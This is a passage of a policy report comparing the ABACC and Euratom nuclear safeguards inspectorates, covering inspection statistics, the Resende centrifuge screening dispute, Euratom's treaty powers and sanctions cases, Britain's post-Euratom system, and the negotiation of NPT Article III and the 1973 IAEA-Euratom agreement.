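ABACC follows up every discrepancy, and treats it as more urgent if the material is closer to weapons use, the quantity is larger or the facility is more important. Under the system Nicolás described, the national authority received a list of open discrepancies at the start of each month, and each item stayed on the list until it was resolved. An unresolved discrepancy may become an anomaly, which the Secretariat must report to the Commission. The Commission then informs the country concerned. If the Commission finds that a country has broken the treaty, it informs both governments, and that country must put the matter right.

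Marzo described a case in which an operator refused to give ABACC's inspectors some information they had asked for. The inspectors returned to Rio and said they could not reach a conclusion about the facility. The Secretary faxed the four members of the Commission. One of them, from the foreign ministry of the country in question, told his minister, who told the president. The president ordered the officials responsible to cooperate, and within a week ABACC had the information and could complete the inspection. Marzo said that at the IAEA, the same problem might have had to wait three months for a meeting of the governing board.

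He did not name the country or the plant, and he was an officer of the agency he was praising. Still, the episode suggests that ABACC's strength lies in its direct access to the two presidents. But a president who wanted to hide something could have backed the operator, leaving ABACC to depend on pressure from the other government.

The same goodwill gives inspectors access that they could not demand. For example, Argentina did not have to report an abandoned, half-built reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires, because the plant held no nuclear material. ABACC asked to see it anyway, and found that construction had stopped and that workers had dismantled parts of it. Marzo admitted that he could not cite a treaty article that gave ABACC the right to follow up a suspicious press report, but he was sure that a well-argued request would succeed.

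### The numbers

ABACC had 75 facilities and other locations under safeguards in 2021, 50 of them in Argentina, and it reports the same total for 2025. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 figures in the table below. The 2020 figures come mostly from Marzo and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from the annual report. Design visits are separate trips to check that a plant still matches its declared layout.

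| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and design visits | 184 | 167 | 173 |
| Inspector-days, including preparation and reports | 889 | 874 | 1,222 |
| Inspector-days per visit | 4.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Seals applied | 805 | 862 | 1,265 |
| ABACC cameras in use | 34 | 39 | 47 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 34 | 42 | 49 |

Of the 184 visits in 2020, 114 were inspections, or about 1.5 per site. The 889 days average 7.8 per inspection if all of them are assigned to inspections, or 4.8 per visit if design visits are included. A team of two would therefore spend about two and a half to four working days on a typical visit, including the briefing and report. ABACC made 112 inspections in 2024 and 119 in 2025, so the rate per site has hardly changed.

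Inspections took much more time in Brazil than in Argentina. In 2024 inspectors spent 156 days in the field on 91 visits to Argentine sites, but 387 days on 82 visits to Brazilian ones. More than half of Argentina's sites are laboratories, stores and similar small installations. Brazil has three of the five enrichment facilities. From April to September 2024, its Angra 2 power station was also moving used fuel into dry storage, which kept ABACC inspectors there almost continuously. The transfer accounts for most of the year's rise in inspector-days.

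ABACC has carried out more than 3,500 inspections since it began, over 350 of them unannounced, according to Marzo (2025) in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*. In 2024 there were 17 unannounced inspections, 15 of them in Brazil.

Inspectors now spend less time on site than they did in 1995, although there is more material to check. They spent 683 days in the field in 1995 and 543 in 2024. The 2024 figure was 60 per cent higher than the 2023 figure, which implies about 340 days in 2023, half the 1995 level. Between 1991 and 2021 the two countries' stock of uranium tripled and their stock of plutonium grew fivefold, while the number of ABACC officers stayed the same. The 1995 figure was high partly because inspectors were still checking the initial inventories early that year. Better equipment has also replaced some visits since then. Marzo called surveillance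 a weak point in 1996, but ABACC now has dozens of cameras, and at four power stations it receives remote reports on whether the equipment is working. It is not possible to tell from these figures whether a diversion would be easier or harder to detect than it was in 1995.

For 2024, ABACC's Secretariat concluded that there was "no evidence of non-compliance". Marzo went further in his foreword to the same annual report, writing that Brazil and Argentina had complied with all the terms of the treaty. The evidence supports only the weaker statement, because an agency that finds no diversion may have deterred it, missed it, or had none to find.

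ABACC's record is good evidence against persistent cheating but weak evidence against a rare attempt. If an inspectorate had only a one in ten chance of catching each diversion, and a state had tried every year for 33 years, the chance of missing every attempt would be about 3 per cent. The chance of missing a single attempt would be 90 per cent. Outsiders could better judge how well ABACC detects diversions if it published how many discrepancies it finds and how long they take to resolve, or the results of tests with deliberately planted errors. Its 2024 annual report counts inspections, seals and samples but not discrepancies.

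### Enrichment on a naval base

The treaty covers all nuclear material in both countries, including material in military hands. This creates a problem at the centrifuge plant near Iperó, which is on a Brazilian navy base. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes. Operators can rearrange the centrifuges fairly quickly to enrich the uranium further, so inspectors want to arrive without warning. But armed forces don't usually let foreigners onto a base unannounced, and the navy also has military secrets and unrelated installations to protect there.

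ABACC began unannounced inspections there in early 1995, under an agreement with the operator and Brazil's nuclear commission. The operator has a list of authorized inspectors and can delay them for at most two hours after they arrive and declare an inspection. A Brazilian official may accompany the inspectors if one reaches the site in time. Otherwise, they go ahead without one.

ABACC has to keep the dates of unannounced inspections in Brazil secret from some of its own staff, because half its officers are Brazilian. Marzo, then one of the two planning officers, said his Argentine colleague would tell him only that an unannounced inspection was likely in the next four weeks. The colleague arranged the rest alone, and Marzo learned the date afterwards. Argentines need no visa for Brazil, so booking their travel did not alert the Brazilian government. A team spent a day flying to Rio and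 half a day preparing, then flew to São Paulo and drove for about an hour to the base. The process took ABACC about three days and gave the operator two hours' notice.

The arrangement addresses the objection that a binational agency will leak secrets, but it still depends on officers keeping those secrets from colleagues in the same agency. ABACC also relied on outside help. The US Department of Energy gave it $400,000 for surveillance equipment, which it first installed at a Brazilian enrichment plant. The Brazilian navy's planned nuclear-powered submarine poses a separate problem, because its fuel may at some point leave normal safeguards.

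### The screened centrifuges at Resende

A two-hour warning can also be too short for an operator with legitimate secrets to protect. In 2000 the state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil contracted with the navy to build a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges of the navy's design. Brazil said that two magnetic bearings in each machine, where others used one, gave it a commercial advantage. Squassoni and Fite write in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil reportedly feared two hours would not be enough to cover the sensitive parts before inspectors came in, so it wanted permanent screens.

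When IAEA inspectors came in April 2004, Brazil let them watch uranium arriving and leaving but kept many centrifuge components out of sight, as Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* recounts. The IAEA was asking for the kind of access it required elsewhere, and Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that the agency was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities. Brazil replied that full access would invite industrial espionage. It also cited the NPT's provision that safeguards should not hamper a member's economic and technological development, as NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions* explains.

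Both sides had a point. Inspectors can check a good deal without seeing a centrifuge. Uranium gas enters the plant and leaves as enriched product and depleted waste. If 1,000 kg of natural uranium goes in and the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, the plant should yield about 111 kg of product enriched to 4 per cent, and 889 kg of waste. By weighing and sampling all three flows, inspectors can confirm that as much uranium-235 leaves the plant as enters it. But these measurements won't reveal a hidden connection through which the operator feeds in undeclared uranium, or new piping that would let the same machines enrich far beyond 4 per cent. To rule those out, inspectors need to see the pipes, though not the centrifuges' bearings.

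The settlement followed roughly this line. On 18 October 2004 Brazil announced that inspectors could view the pipes and valves while other components stayed behind panels, and the head of its nuclear commission said the IAEA no longer wanted "total and unrestricted access". Inspectors visited the next day. They returned from 16 to 18 November to verify the plant's design (Los Angeles Times, *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*). On 25 November the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that he said would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets (Arms Control Association, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, 2005).

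Squassoni and Fite describe what appear to be the terms. Brazil could hide the bearings from view in the plant's first module, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The IAEA would place extra seals and surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the machines.

*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), published in Science shortly before the deal, warned that the plant could fuel several nuclear weapons a year if Brazil configured it to do so, and that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran. Rumours also persisted that the screens hid a centrifuge design Brazil had covertly acquired from abroad, which Brazil denied. IAEA officials were still reportedly confident in the arrangement. Inspection at Resende has since become routine enough that in December 2025 ABACC used the plant to train six of its own inspectors alongside six from the IAEA.

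ABACC hardly appears in these accounts of the dispute. Argentina, the neighbour with the most at stake, had been inspecting Brazilian nuclear sites for more than a decade, and mutual inspection had reassured it. But foreign critics did not think Argentina's access fully answered their doubts, and the IAEA had to satisfy itself.

The redesigned casings may be the most useful detail for planning inspections of other sensitive technology. At the first module, Brazil and the IAEA spent most of a year negotiating how to inspect machines that already existed. For later modules, before anyone built the machines, engineers could separate what inspectors needed to see from what the owner wanted to hide.

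## How Euratom inspects

Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. Companies and laboratories that hold nuclear material report directly to the Commission, which can penalise them. ABACC has no such direct authority over operators.

Six countries signed the Euratom Treaty in 1957, eleven years before the NPT. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, gives two reasons for the treaty's inspection system. The United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material, insisted that its exports stay in civilian use and remain traceable. Inspection was also a way to keep West Germany from building nuclear weapons.

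### The treaty's powers

In the safeguards chapter of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear material is not diverted from its "intended uses as declared by the users". Inspectors therefore check whether an operator is doing what it declared, which is not quite the same as checking whether the use is peaceful. The Commission must also ensure that operators keep promises Euratom has made to outsiders, such as conditions on imported uranium. Euratom has cooperation agreements with nine countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia.

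Articles 78 and 79 require the declarations and records that inspectors check. Anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must declare its basic technical characteristics, which cover its design and how it accounts for material. Operators must also keep records of the material they use, produce or transport. They notify their government of what they send to the Commission, but the government has no right to intervene. The Commission must also approve the chemical methods of any plant that reprocesses used fuel, and the IAEA has no comparable power over operators.

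Article 81 governs access. The Commission consults a state before an inspector's first assignment there, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. Inspectors who show their credentials may "at all times" enter any place, see any data and question anyone who works with the material, as far as their task requires. The state can send officials with them, provided the officials don't cause delay.

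If anyone refuses inspectors entry, the Commission applies to the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. An operator could move or conceal a lot in that time, so in urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. National authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in. ABACC had no such recourse to a court when an operator withheld information, so it had to rely on a national president's willingness to help.

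The Commission can also act against a government. Under Article 82 it can direct a member state to end a breach by a set date. If the state does not comply, the Commission can take it straight to court, without the preliminary exchange that ordinary EU cases require. For companies, Article 83 lists four sanctions in order of severity:

1. a warning;
2. the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
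3. up to four months under an administrator or board that the Commission and the member state appoint together;
4. the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

Article 86 helps explain the last sanction, because it makes Euratom the formal owner of special fissile material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The ownership is largely nominal, since Article 87 leaves the companies that hold the material free to use it. But the Court of Justice concluded in 1978 that, because Euratom owns the material, any loss or misuse of it is Euratom's concern.

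Article 84 forbids the Commission to treat material differently based on its intended use. But it excludes material for defence once it is being specially processed for that purpose, or has been stored at a military establishment under an operational plan.

### From declaration to site visit

Much of the checking happens before inspectors travel. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018) describes how this worked in Britain. Operators sent their accounts electronically, and software checked them for lateness, formatting errors and inconsistencies. Another automated check, called transit matching, compared every declared shipment between two accounting zones in the EU with the declared receipt. For example, if a Belgian plant reported sending 500 kg of uranium to Spain and the Spanish plant reported receiving 480 kg, the Commission would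 see the difference at once.

A common authority can compare the declarations from both ends of a cross-border shipment, whereas a national inspectorate sees only its own end. Inspectors cannot catch a shipment this way if neither side declares it, and a cargo can still disappear on the way, as a uranium cargo did in 1968.

On site, inspectors compare the accounts with the underlying operating records and check that the plant still matches its declared design. They then verify the material itself. Large plants have fixed measuring instruments, cameras and seals, while a laboratory with a small stock may need only simple checks.

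Euratom's system has grown from about 140 installations in the 1960s to around 700, plus more than 1,500 small holders of nuclear material. Inspectors announce most visits in advance, partly because diverting material from an installation such as a power reactor is technically difficult. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the Commission counted 82 inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021 that were unannounced or came with at most 48 hours' notice. Inspectors carried out some of these jointly with the IAEA, at its request. Britain's departure from Euratom may explain part of the fall, and the pandemic disrupted both years.

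In 2020, Euratom made roughly one such inspection for every nine installations. ABACC made 17 unannounced inspections at about 75 sites in 2024, or one for every four or five. The comparison is rough because the two agencies cover different mixes of plants and Euratom's count includes visits with short notice. Still, Euratom does not seem to use surprise inspections more often than ABACC, despite its stronger legal powers.

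### What changed in 2025

The treaty leaves the details of reporting to a regulation written by the European Commission and approved by the Council, which represents the member governments. When the Commission published the replacement for the 2005 regulation, it explained that a 2022 evaluation had found that the old version worked but was gradually becoming less effective as technology and the industry changed. The Commission proposed the new rules in December 2023, and they took effect in July 2025. That pace is workable for nuclear plants, which run for decades, but rules for AI chips would be out of date long before the process ended.

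The main change in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) concerns new plants. Developers of larger installations must send a preliminary declaration as soon as they have settled the main design options, and no later than their first application for a construction licence. The full declaration is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. This early notice lets inspectors ask for a camera position or sampling point while it is still cheap to provide. The redesigned centrifuge casings at Resende served the same purpose.

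The regulation also takes what the Commission calls a more graded approach, with lighter duties where the material is less useful for weapons. It draws the line with a unit called the effective kilogram. Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

A tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent is therefore 1.6 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.04²), while a tonne enriched to 90 per cent is 810. Squaring the enrichment gives material close to weapons grade far more weight in the accounts than ordinary fuel. The 1976 rules already used this unit. Under the new rules, a site that normally holds no more than one effective kilogram can have simpler requirements, and the Commission can set them for several operators of such sites in a single decision.

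Operators must now submit their declarations and accounting reports electronically. They report every change in their stock within 15 days of the end of the month, unless the Commission has agreed otherwise for a site. The regulation also adds templates for types of plant expected soon, such as novel reactors and deep repositories for used fuel.

For each larger installation, the Commission adopts a decision addressed to the operator by name. The decision sets the accounting zones, the points where the operator must measure material, the frequency of stocktaking and the list of essential equipment. The Commission must consult the member state closely, but the decision binds the operator, and the state receives a copy.

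### Three sanctions cases

The Commission has imposed sanctions in eight cases, all between 1990 and 2006, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Seven were warnings and one placed a company under administration. Four of the operators were British, two Spanish, one French and one German.

The administration case began at Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made reactor fuel at Lingen, in north-west Germany, and regularly returned empty containers to its parent company in Richland, Washington. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), workers moved two containers on 8 May 1990 to take out a box of uranium pellets, then left them by mistake beside the store for empty containers. Three boxes holding about 147 kg of low-enriched material were still inside. On 11 May another employee loaded the two containers onto a lorry with 72 empty ones. He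 noticed the labels warning of radioactivity, assumed that the containers were empty and relabelled them.

The containers flew from Luxembourg to Seattle and reached Richland on 15 May. A routine radiation check there revealed the uranium, which nobody at Lingen had noticed was missing. Richland told Lingen the same day, and Lingen told the Commission the next day. The intact seals showed that nobody had removed anything on the way.

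The loss was small by weapons standards. The boxes held about 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifteenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium, and amounted to less than 0.2 effective kilograms. Euratom's general rules required advance notice only of exports above one effective kilogram, but the Commission's specific provisions for Lingen also required notice of smaller ones.

The Commission accepted that the company had been negligent and had not meant to divert anything, but considered a warning too mild because the missing records and lack of notice had made its job impossible. On 1 August it placed the plant under administration for four months. The administrators could see every document and give any instruction to managers or staff, but only on safeguards. They began on 21 August.

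In October the company asked the European Court of Justice to annul the decision. Under the treaty an appeal suspends a sanction unless the Court orders otherwise. The Commission asked for such an order in November, and the Court granted it on 7 December in *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), two weeks before the administration was due to end. By then the company had said it did not oppose the administration continuing. A more stubborn company might have delayed the sanction for much of the four months by appealing.

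Euratom's inspectors did not help find the uranium. They would probably have learned of the loss about seven weeks later, at the annual stocktaking. That would have been well within the IAEA's one-year detection goal for such material, but far too late to stop the shipment.

Euratom inspectors did raise the alarm at Dounreay, in the north of Scotland, where the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority had rebuilt a plant that recovered uranium from ash, scrap and other residues. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992), the inspectors pointed out unrecorded transfers of material after a stocktaking in March 1991. The operator modified the plant that August, but the unrecorded transfers continued. In November, after its own stocktaking found an unacceptably large amount of material unaccounted for, the operator shut the plant, informed the Commission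 and set up an inquiry.

Inspectors spent the next two months looking for the cause. They found that nobody had measured the uranium in some of the tanks and solvents, that staff seemed to have underestimated the weight of slags, swabs and sweepings, and that the November stocktaking had left some material out. The operator washed out the plant and counted again. By February 1992 the remaining gap was not significantly different from zero.

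The Commission found no evidence of diversion and issued a warning on 4 March. It chose this mildest sanction largely because the plant was already shut, so the problems could not recur before it restarted. The operator had to explain its improvements at least two weeks before restarting and report on how they were working within a month of the restart. If it did not, the Commission would consider a further sanction. The warning came a year after the inspectors' first complaint, and for much of that year the plant's records did not reliably show how much uranium it held.

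The European Commission issued its most recent sanction, a formal warning, on 15 February 2006 to British Nuclear Group Sellafield, which ran the large Sellafield nuclear site in north-west England. In its announcement, the Commission referred to its task of ensuring that operators have accounting and administrative procedures to keep material in its declared peaceful use (European Commission, 2006). As at Dounreay, the Commission did not take any control of the site.

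The Lingen and Dounreay cases are good evidence that a regional authority can discipline a company that admits its mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it can discipline one that resists with its government's support. An administrator can take over only if the Commission and the government agree on the appointment, and the treaty relies on member states to see that sanctions are carried out. The Commission has never used its power to withdraw nuclear material. It has imposed no sanctions since 2006, which could mean that operators have improved, that the Commission now settles problems informally, or that it has become more reluctant to punish.

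### France, and Britain as a member

France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons. Article 84 forbids discrimination by intended use, so Euratom inspects French civil material as it does other members', and only defence material is exempt. The Court of Justice upheld the military exclusion in 2005 and 2006, in two cases the Commission brought against Britain. Civil and defence material are harder to separate in practice, because some French installations may serve both civil and defence production. The 2025 regulation has a separate chapter of procedures for these installations.

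Euratom inspects more widely in France than the IAEA does. Under a 1981 agreement, the IAEA inspects only certain civil installations there. *Inspections*, a French engineering reference published by Techniques de l'Ingénieur, reports that Euratom inspections there far outnumber the IAEA's.

According to the same reference, every planned inspection starts with a formal notification and "it is France that is inspected", even on a company's site, so the Commission does not deal with companies alone. France cannot veto an inspection, but its authorities keep their own record of what the inspectors do. *Centralized Monitoring Of Inspection Data In France* (Debruyne and Breton, 2021) describes how a state institute collects data on Euratom's inspections for the committee that represents the government in Euratom matters.

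Britain had a similar arrangement while it was a member. Its agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, in force from August 1978, was the first by a nuclear-weapon state, according to *BREXATOM* (2019). The IAEA could inspect the facilities Britain offered, while Euratom covered all civil material. At Dounreay, for example, the military and civil installations were physically separate, and the 1992 warning concerned a civil plant.

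### What Britain had to build

Britain left Euratom and the EU on 31 January 2020, but Euratom safeguards applied there until the end of that year. During Britain's membership, the Commission kept the central accounts for all British civil nuclear material, so Britain had no complete system of its own. Mina Golshan of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator, told members of parliament in October 2017 that membership had made it unnecessary to build that capacity. By then ONR had recruited four specialists and needed another 10 to 12 inspectors as a first step, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill (First sitting)* (2017). Utility Week reported that ONR had 13 safeguards officers, just over half the number it needed, when the government published its first quarterly update on the withdrawal.

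Besides staff, Britain needed new domestic law, new agreements with the IAEA and arrangements with trading partners such as the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. ONR also had to train nuclear material accountants and install a purpose-built reporting system, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The UK government also had to decide how much of Euratom's regime to reproduce. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Golshan explained that Britain's international obligations centred on reporting on certain eligible facilities and opening them to the IAEA, while Euratom's regime had its own scope. The new domestic rules cover all holders of civil nuclear material, including universities and small businesses.

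According to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, ONR regulates 67 material balance areas and more than 130 small holders. In 2025 it made 20 inspections and asked for improvements after two of them. The IAEA made 31 inspections at four facilities it had designated. ONR also sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports, with about half a million lines of data. ONR made 26 inspections in 2024 and the IAEA made 37, according to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2024*.

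For years after the handover, British domestic rules and the IAEA agreement required different reporting formats, and reports translated between them did not always match the records at the sites. Amended regulations came into effect in July 2026, five and a half years after Euratom inspections ended. According to ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026), operators are now replacing their Euratom-style design declarations with the IAEA's standard questionnaires.

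Britain moved from Euratom inspections to its own with an established regulator, a large nuclear industry and several years' notice. A smaller country would find it harder. Members of a supranational inspectorate don't each have to pay for a full system, but they depend on the shared one. Argentina and Brazil kept their national authorities, so either could leave ABACC with much of its national system intact.

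### ABACC and Euratom compared

| | ABACC | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Argentine and Brazilian specialists on short assignments, each in the other's country | Inspectors whom the European Commission recruits and employs |
| Legal power | A treaty between two governments, which ABACC applies through their national authorities | Law that binds operators directly, backed by court orders for access |
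| Sanctions | None of its own; it reports breaches to the two governments | Warning, loss of benefits, administration for up to four months, withdrawal of material |
| Military material | Covered, with special arrangements for sensitive sites | Excluded once in defence processing or military storage; among current members this concerns France |
| National level | National authorities oversee operators and pass on their reports; governments propose the inspectors | Operators report straight to the Commission; governments are consulted and must help to enforce its decisions |

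## Independence from the inspected states and the role of the IAEA

ABACC and Euratom both belong to the states they inspect, which raises the old objection that they may protect those states. An inspectorate is independent if the inspected governments cannot decide what its inspectors examine or report. That depends largely on who chooses and pays the inspectors, who can deny them access, and who can suppress an unfavorable finding.

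On paper, ABACC has little independence from the two governments, which propose its inspectors, pay their salaries and fill its governing Commission. Asked in 1996 whether the governments put pressure on the agency, Marzo said he had never felt any, because both wanted to show the world that ABACC was serious. He also said that its officers earned about twice the average salary for similar posts, partly to keep them independent. Any one member state has less influence over Euratom's inspectors, who work for the European Commission.

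ABACC's main protection is that neither Argentina nor Brazil has much reason to cover for the other. That reassures the two countries, but not a third country that suspects them of agreeing to ignore each other's violations.

A regional agency's clean report is less reassuring if outsiders suspect the agency of withholding bad findings. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is diverting material, and that inspectors would detect a diversion 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the outsider believes that the agency reports everything it finds, a clean report lowers the estimate to about 2 per cent. If the outsider believes that the agency would withhold half of its bad findings, the same report lowers it only to about 6 per cent. A clean report from a second inspectorate, equally skilled and with no reason to withhold anything, could then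 lower the estimate to about 1 per cent, but only if that inspectorate gathered its own evidence. If it merely repeated the first agency's findings, the estimate would stay at 6 per cent. This is the argument for requiring an independent conclusion, which an inspectorate reaches from its own evidence rather than adopting another body's finding.

### American doubts in 1958

Euratom began on 1 January 1958 and soon asked the United States to help it install reactors with a total capacity of a million kilowatts by 1963. Countries that received American research reactors had agreed to let American inspectors visit them, as Bunn (2006) explains in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*. Euratom wanted to carry out its own inspections. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the new IAEA, thought his agency should do them. He warned that an exemption for Euratom would undermine the IAEA and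 encourage other regions to seek the same for agencies of their own, such as a "Latinatom".

According to Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, some American officials wanted the IAEA to cover nuclear exports to Western Europe, while others saw Euratom's safeguards as a way to unite Western Europe and tie it more closely to the United States. The second group won, and Secretary of State Dulles gave its reasons to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission in May 1958, in *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles to the Chairman*. Two months of talks had convinced him that Euratom would break off negotiations if the United States insisted on doing its own inspections. He wrote that the new Community needed equal status and could not accept outside inspection until the major powers did. He considered IAEA inspection politically impossible because its teams might include Soviet and East European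 staff. He also expected that giving Euratom the responsibility would encourage it to build an effective system.

The United States did not simply take Euratom at its word. The Atomic Energy Commission and the State Department set out the terms in a progress report, which Lay circulated in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*:

- Both sides had to accept the principles of the inspection system, which also had to be compatible with the IAEA's.
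- American experts would help Euratom set the system up, and the two sides would consult often about how it was working.
- Each side could use agreed scientific methods to verify that the other's system was effective.
- The United States could end the whole programme if Euratom departed from the principles.
- If the IAEA established a system of its own, the two sides would discuss handing the work over to it.

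The report called the arrangement "entirely adequate" but said to expect complaints from countries with different terms. It justified the exception by citing American support for European unity and the Euratom countries' ties to the United States through NATO.

The United States' agreement to rely on Euratom's inspections is the clearest case of an outside power accepting a regional agency's inspections without the IAEA. It is weak evidence that the inspections had earned that trust, because Euratom had no inspectorate until 1960. The United States was relying on an ally's promises, its own part in designing the system, and its ability to stop supplying fuel, and it also wanted to sell the reactors.

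### The bargaining over Article III

The Soviet Union had no such reasons to trust Euratom. When it negotiated the NPT with the United States in the 1960s, Article III, on safeguards, became the hardest part to settle. Bunn, one of the American negotiators, describes the positions.

The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which it accepted as a nuclear-weapon state, but it would not allow inspections of its own civil plants. In April 1967, Soviet negotiators were still insisting that the article mention the IAEA and not Euratom, according to *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* (Hughes, 1967).

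West Germany and Italy opposed IAEA inspection, partly because the inspectors might be Soviet nationals. They were also unsure about giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons, which made the Soviet demand harder to dismiss. Belgium and the Netherlands supported a treaty even if it brought some inspection beyond Euratom's. Luxembourg tended to agree but played little part, and France stayed out of the negotiations.

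The United States wanted a treaty with the Soviet Union but did not want to quarrel with its allies. Its draft of August 1965 asked parties only to "cooperate in facilitating" safeguards by the IAEA or an equivalent, which could include Euratom. That November the UN General Assembly voted 93 to 0 to call for a treaty "void of any loopholes". The next American draft, in 1966, contained no provision for inspection.

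The deputy director of the American arms control agency had meanwhile suggested a compromise modeled on company accounting. Euratom's inspectors would be like a company's own bookkeepers, and the IAEA's like outside accountants who periodically check the bookkeepers' work. At first the proposal persuaded neither West Germany nor Italy.

The breakthrough came in informal talks in Geneva between Bunn and a Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev. Timerbaev proposed that states could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". This wording would let Euratom negotiate one agreement for its members without being named in the treaty. Neither delegation had permission to offer such a text, so the Americans reported it to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. In an October 1967 aide-memoire to Commissioner Martino, the American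 ambassador Robert Schaetzel accepted a "Soviet draft", probably the same text, because it would let Euratom's non-nuclear members bargain with the IAEA as a group (Schaetzel, 1967). The two governments presented an agreed article on 18 January 1968.

Euratom's non-nuclear members signed the NPT but delayed ratifying it until the IAEA had worked out inspection standards they could accept. The IAEA could not easily ignore them, because a treaty without West Germany and Italy would have left out the countries that worried the Soviet Union most. Belonging to a regional agency therefore gave these states more bargaining power over the terms of their own inspection, which an outsider could reasonably see as either an advantage of the regional model or a reason for caution about it.

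### The settlement of 1973

Seven states, Euratom and the IAEA signed the resulting agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Specialists call it INFCIRC/193, the number under which the IAEA published *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973). The arrangement closely matches the comparison with accountants. Euratom keeps and checks the central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly report of changes. The IAEA then verifies the findings of Euratom's system. As in the model agreement, the IAEA must make its own measurements, avoid unnecessary duplication, and take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is.

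A protocol to the agreement turned these principles into working rules. The two agencies estimated in advance how much inspection each plant needed, and under normal conditions that estimate was a maximum. Euratom told the IAEA which items it planned to inspect, so that the IAEA could decide whether to attend. IAEA inspectors who attended were to watch Euratom's inspectors, wherever that was enough for their purpose. They could make their own checks if the detailed arrangements provided for them, or if an essential and urgent need arose that nobody could have foreseen. Euratom gave the IAEA its working papers from the inspections the IAEA attended and its reports on the others.

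The final judgement stayed with the IAEA. If its governing board finds that it cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council. Before doing so, it must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state a chance to reassure it. Either side can take most other disputes about the agreement to a panel of five arbitrators, but the panel cannot overturn such a finding.

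This arrangement answered, in principle, the objection that Euratom's members were inspecting themselves, because the IAEA, which included the Soviet Union, could reject Euratom's conclusions. It also meant that Euratom's inspectors would do most of the work inside West German and Italian plants, as both countries wanted.

### Two inspectors for every job

The arrangement turned out to require a lot of staff time. Observing saved the IAEA little of it, because an observer has to stay as long as the inspector at work. At some plants the agencies carried out checks in joint teams, but both still had to send staff.

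*Safeguards in the European Union*, by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, measures inspection effort in person-days. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant. Only seven of the roughly 257 sites covered by the agreement made reactor fuel, but they took 60 per cent of the inspection effort. A German plant making uranium fuel needed 450 IAEA person-days a year under observation. Joint teams took 650 and about 400 at two plants making mixed-oxide fuel, which combines uranium with plutonium.

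The IAEA and Euratom also duplicated laboratory work. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries, and Euratom probably took at least as many for its own laboratory. About half the total would have been enough. Each agency was also developing its own video surveillance system.

In September 1991 the two agencies set up a working group to review the arrangements. The group found that they duplicated much of each other's work and that inspections were far more intensive than those the IAEA carried out elsewhere. It recommended ending both observation and joint teams. On 28 April 1992 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, and the European commissioner Cardoso e Cunha agreed on a replacement, the New Partnership Approach.

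Its central principle was "one job, one person". A single inspector from either agency would do each task, and quality checks would allow the other agency to rely on the result. At an ordinary power reactor, for example, the basic programme became one full inventory check a year and three quarterly visits, and one inspector from either agency could make each visit. Euratom's inspectors could fit and remove sealed cameras that the IAEA also relied on. A device on each camera would confirm where they had installed it, and staff from both agencies would review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

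The IAEA's effort fell sharply, as the person-days per year reported by Thorstensen and Chitumbo show.

| IAEA inspection | 1990–91 or earlier arrangements | New Partnership Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| First mixed-oxide plant | 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide plant | 410 | 290 (in 1993) |
| All sites under the 1973 agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

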